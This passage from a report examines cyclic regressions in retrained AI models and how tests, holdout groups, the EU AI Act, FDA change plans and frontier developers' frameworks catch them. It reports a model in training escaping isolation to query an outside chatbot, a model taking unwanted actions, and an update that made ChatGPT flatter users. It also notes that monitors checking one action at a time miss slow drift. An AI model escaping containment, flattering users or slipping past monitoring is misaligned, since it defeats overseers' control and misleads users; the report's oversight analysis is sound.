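| Autocorrelation | 16 for a correlation of 0.5, 96 for 0.2, and at least two full cycles | checking many cycle lengths |
| Question-by-question comparison with archived versions | 7 for one return in a six-version cycle, 12 for two full cycles | questions that every version finds hard |

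### Old tests, records and comparison groups

The faults that came back in code from Gemini and OpenAI's models are a good reason to keep a test even after several versions in a row have passed it. A company does not have to run its whole archive every time. If it draws 1,000 tests at random from an archive of 10,000 for each version, a returning fault that affects 50 of the archived tests has only a 0.5 percent chance of being missed. A fixed rotation would be riskier. If the company split the archive into six parts and ran one part per version, each part would always run at the same phase of a six-version cycle and could miss faults that appear only at other phases.

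The archive should include the models as well as the tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to reuse old results for Gemini 1.5 because Google no longer offers it.

The company also needs to record how it made each version, including where the data came from, how much history it used, the penalty, the release dates, and any changes to instructions or rater guidelines. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new ratio of successive changes comes from users' reactions or a new training rule. Liley and colleagues suggest that data from earlier rounds could reveal an oscillation and help a company avoid it, but they warn that separating the model's effect from outside drift will usually require more frequent observations within each round.

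A comparison group that the model does not affect, like the unscored patients that Liley and colleagues proposed, makes this separation easier. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) worked out the idea for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors try to prevent with aspirin. Women in the group would get the same care as before the score existed. Women who received a score but no treatment would not be an adequate substitute, because the score influenced who went untreated.

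The size of the group is a compromise, because its members lose the benefit of the score, but a group that is too small makes the next score inaccurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as gradual drift, a hospital can keep the total cost growing no faster than N^(2/3) in a population of size N. A population 1,000 times as large then has about 100 times the cost, or a tenth as much per person. With an updating method that leaves a lasting bias, the total cost grows in proportion to the population. They conclude that it can be unethical not to hold back a group, although the patients in that group gain little from being held back.

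A comparison group also helps with monitoring. If doctors prevent an emergency that a model predicted, the prediction looks like a false alarm, so a useful model can appear to be getting worse. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng et al., 2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations and found that the choice of procedure matters. Drivers in the same city share the roads, however, so no group of them is unaffected. The comparison would have to be between cities or between days.

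Another method tests whether predictions change the data. The procedure in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) divides cases into bands, for example by income, and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, whatever the model would have predicted. After a set time, it swaps them. If new cases become more common in whichever bands have the favourable prediction, the predictions are attracting them. This separates the model's effect from outside drift, but a lender could hardly approve and refuse loans in alternating income bands, so the method suits low-stakes predictions.

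### Returning to an old version

Rolling back to an archived version can stop harm quickly, as it did when OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But the archived test results only show how the old model performed when it was tested, and users, opponents and other companies' models may have changed since then.

The bank and the fraudsters are an extreme example. As their strategies circle, the filter performs worst a quarter of a circle after it performs best. The filter is the same at both points, and only the fraudsters' strategy differs. If the bank responded to its bad results by restoring the filter that had performed best, it would reinstall the one already in use.

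A company should therefore test an old version on current data before restoring it, just as it would test a new one. It also has to change how it retrains. Suppose each version of the invented assistant depends only on the one before. If the company restores version 3 and retrains the same way, it will get versions 4, 5 and 6 again, and the failure rate will climb back to 3.5 percent.

A company could also roll back only partially. Sheng and Lu tested a system that sends a request to the old model when the new one seems likely to get it wrong. This could preserve many improvements, but the company would have to run both models and would need access to their internal calculations to predict the errors. Sheng and Lu present the system only as a proof of concept.

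### Harmless swings, testing costs and leaked questions

Many swings need no correction. If the limit for the assistant were 4 percent, every version would meet it, and forcing the loop to settle might make the model less accurate, as the penalty did in Hardt's linear loop. But nobody can know a swing is harmless without testing its worst phase. Swings can also do harm by themselves, as they did in the two-road game.

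Cost is a weaker objection to automated tests than to tests with people. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 11,900 programs per model and budgeted $600 for access to eight commercial models, or about $75 each. They also needed a computing cluster for the open models. A seven-day trial with users, like those Meta ran, is much harder to repeat. A company that releases versions as often as Cursor does could run automated tests on every version and choose versions at random for the slower trials.

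The more often a developer repeats a test, the greater the risk that engineers will adjust the model until it passes or that the questions will leak into the training data. The code-security benchmark is older than most of the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, so some of those models may have trained on its tasks. They point out that this could exaggerate the improvements but could not explain the weaknesses that came back. Developers can therefore still learn from a worse result on an old test, even when they can't rely on a better one.

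New, private questions reduce this risk, but scores on them can't be compared directly with earlier scores. A tester can restore the comparison by also giving the new questions to the archived versions, which could not have trained on them.

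## Approval rules for models that keep changing

Finding a returning fault helps only if somebody can stop the version that contains it. If a model changes monthly, or every five hours like Cursor's, a full assessment of each version might take longer than the version stays in use. Approval rules therefore let some changes through without a new assessment. How likely they are to catch a cycle depends largely on what each new version is compared with.

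Suppose an early version of a model makes a harmful mistake in 5 percent of cases. The developer brings the rate down to 1 percent, gets the model approved and keeps retraining it. Over the next six months the rate climbs back to 5 percent, and over the following six it falls again. If the developer releases n versions a year, version t has a rate of

$$3\%-2\%\times\cos\frac{2\pi t}{n}$$

and no version is more than 4 sin(π/n) percentage points worse than the one before.

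| New version | Versions per year | Largest rise between neighbouring versions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| every month | 12 | 1.0 |
| every week | 52 | 0.24 |
| every five hours | 1,752 | 0.007 |

A rule that allows each version to be up to one point worse than its predecessor would pass every version in the table. Frequent releases weaken this rule because they divide the same increase into smaller steps. With 1,000 test cases per version, chance typically shifts the measured difference between two versions by about 0.8 points, which is enough to hide the weekly increases. But if the developer compares every version with the approved one and allows the same one-point rise, the third monthly update fails because its rate is 3 percent. A fixed limit of 2 percent would also stop that update.

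### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and the AI in some medical devices. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud, so it would cover the two lenders' models, which kept swapping rules, but not the bank's fraud filter.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 15* explicitly covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures against any loops that remain.

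How much of this applies to cycles depends on what "biased" means. The two lenders' models misjudged whichever bad applicants had just switched to them. The duty covers these lenders if "biased" means any systematic error, but it may not if "biased" means unfair to a group of people.

The duty may also leave out ordinary retraining. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note in the Act, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A program that updates itself fits this description better than a model that engineers retrain and release each month, even if both learn from data they influenced. But Article 15 also requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes robustness research as countering undesired changes in a model's outputs, which can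 originate in its training data. A model whose rate of harmful mistakes swings between 1 and 5 percent has this problem, regardless of how its developer retrains it.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", which the recital defines as a change that may affect compliance or a change in the system's purpose.

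For systems that keep learning, *Article 43* makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance. The provider must have described these changes, and the resulting changes in performance, in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

A lender could use this exception in two ways. It could promise to retrain monthly and release a version only if its rate of harmful mistakes is at most one percentage point above the previous version's. Or it could promise that no version's rate will exceed 2 percent. Under the second promise, an update with a rate of 3 percent falls outside the plan and may need a new assessment. Under the first, the rate could reach 5 percent over successive updates without breaking the plan. An authority could still object that the plan never ensured continued compliance, but only after examining the plan.

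The Act does not make clear whether a series of small changes can together require reassessment. The recital refers to "a change" that may affect compliance, so a provider could argue that each monthly update is too small to count. A regulator could answer that the system now in use differs substantially from the one the provider assessed. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since otherwise a provider could avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into parts.

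If the plan fails to catch the cycle, monitoring after release might. Providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and use them to check that it still complies. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this should help providers deal more quickly with risks from systems that keep learning. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, severe damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. A slow rise in mistakes might not cause any single incident that requires a report, so the provider would have to notice it in its own data.

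Most of these duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

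According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the definition of those systems and Article 15. Article 43 and the monitoring duty are elsewhere in the Act, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026, so they may already apply on paper. But they will have little practical effect until the definition applies too. No provider has yet had to prove to an EU authority that it controls a feedback loop, and nobody knows how strictly authorities will interpret "as far as possible".

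### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already gives this kind of advance permission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts:

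- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the maker to test each one.
- A protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and release the update.
- An impact assessment that compares the modified device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, as well as the cumulative effect of all of them.

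A rule against slow change needs both the comparison with the original and the attention to cumulative effects, and the EU exception does not spell out either. But the maker writes the impact assessment before making any of the changes. The plan may list "retrain every month" as a single item, even though each round uses data that the last round influenced. To predict the effect of ten rounds, the maker would have to know how doctors and patients will react to versions that do not exist yet. The test criteria for each round are therefore a more reliable safeguard than the impact assessment.

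Those criteria can also fail if an earlier version of the model influenced the test data. In the case of the hospital risk score that Liley and colleagues studied, doctors could have protected patients because the old version rated them high-risk. A new version could then call those patients safe and pass a test on recent records, because the records show that they did well. More test cases of the same kind would not reveal the error. The maker would need a comparison group or results collected after a limited release.

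Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. It helps medical staff without special training take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe. The FDA's rule for this type of software requires the maker to say in advance how large a change must be before it could affect safety, and which measurements and pass marks it will use to test smaller changes. Images taken with the software's help could train later versions, but its advice does not change the hearts in the images, so feedback should be much weaker than with a risk score that changes patients' treatment. The authorisation shows that the FDA will accept a plan for future changes, but not how well such a plan would handle strong feedback.

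### When frontier developers test again

Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT fall under a different part of the AI Act, the rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. No official standards exist for these models, so the Commission refers companies to a Code of Practice. Frontier developers, the most advanced ones, describe in their own frameworks when they will retest a model.

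Some developers have used the amount of training to decide when to reassess a model. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning. Google DeepMind aimed that year to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Such triggers add up small updates, an advantage over comparing each version only with the one before it. But they measure the training put into a model, and a little training on users' reactions can change its behaviour a great deal.

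OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses capability thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. When OpenAI revised the framework, it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent updates.

That announcement appeared on 15 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI began releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The framework tracked biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and left persuasion to other policies. OpenAI could therefore have followed the framework fully and still released the update.

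OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, covers later changes in more detail. It applies to extreme risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment and an updated safety report if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risks have been "materially undermined". A serious incident could be such a reason, and so could further training that changes a model's capabilities.

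Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code of Practice.

Because the comparison is with the last update of the report, not the last version, many small gains in capability would eventually count. But capability is what a model can do, not how it usually behaves, so the model in the example could keep the same capabilities while its rate of harmful mistakes rose from 1 to 5 percent. OpenAI's promise to reassess would still apply once the company had reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer held. To find that out early, it would have to run tests, but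 the framework makes these optional. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

The six-month interval is also long compared with the time a chat model stays in use. At OpenAI's recent pace of replacement, a typical model would leave ChatGPT after about five months, before its first six-month decision if the interval starts at release. OpenAI publishes safety results for each major new model, so the risks are still examined. But to notice that a behavior faded in one model and returned three models later, someone has to compare the reports, which works only if OpenAI repeated the same tests.

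OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds earlier reviews. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research in isolation, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. For its most capable models, it also looks back at warnings from the staff stage to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

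These reviews would help against a cycle if every update went through the stages again. But if OpenAI treats a small update as part of an already released model, the update does not go through the stages again and may not trigger a review.

OpenAI's monitoring has caught sudden failures. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop work after a clear breach. But a fault that grows by a quarter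 of a point each week produces no clear breach, so a monitor that checks one action at a time would miss it unless someone also counted how often each kind of failure occurred.

OpenAI has reused old failures as tests in another setting. After a model took actions its users had not wanted, OpenAI replayed some of those situations with new monitoring before restoring staff access. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Replaying the same situations with every later version would show whether a model had returned to its old behaviour in situations like these.

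### Safety cases that change with the model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework so that one set of safeguards covers both training and deployment.

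A safety case written once, like a test of a single version, may no longer hold after the model changes. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), based on methods for self-driving cars. The developer links each claim in the safety case to measurements that it keeps taking after release. When a measurement crosses its limit, software flags every claim that depends on it, and the developer has to review those claims. The paper demonstrates the method on a template for cyberattack risks, so it still needs a trial on a product that retrains on its users' reactions.

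The result depends on which claims the developer chooses. In the example at the start of this section, the claim "no version makes harmful mistakes in more than 2 percent of cases" becomes false in the third month, but the claim "no version is more than one point worse than the last" stays true all year. Software could confirm the second claim after every release while the model returned to its unsafe state.

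A good case would also include a claim about the loop, such as that users' reactions do not reward the model for dropping its refusals. Evidence could come from a comparison group or from a small, deliberate change to the deployed model. This claim could fail before the number of harmful mistakes rose much, giving the developer time to change the training instead of withdrawing a version. The claim would fit in the governance framework because OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

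One risk of revisable safety cases is that a developer can respond to a crossed limit by raising it. The limit might go from 2 to 2.5 percent and later to 3, loosening in steps as small as the updates it permits. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. If developers did the same for the limits in their safety cases, outsiders could compare each new limit with the one that applied when the model was first released.
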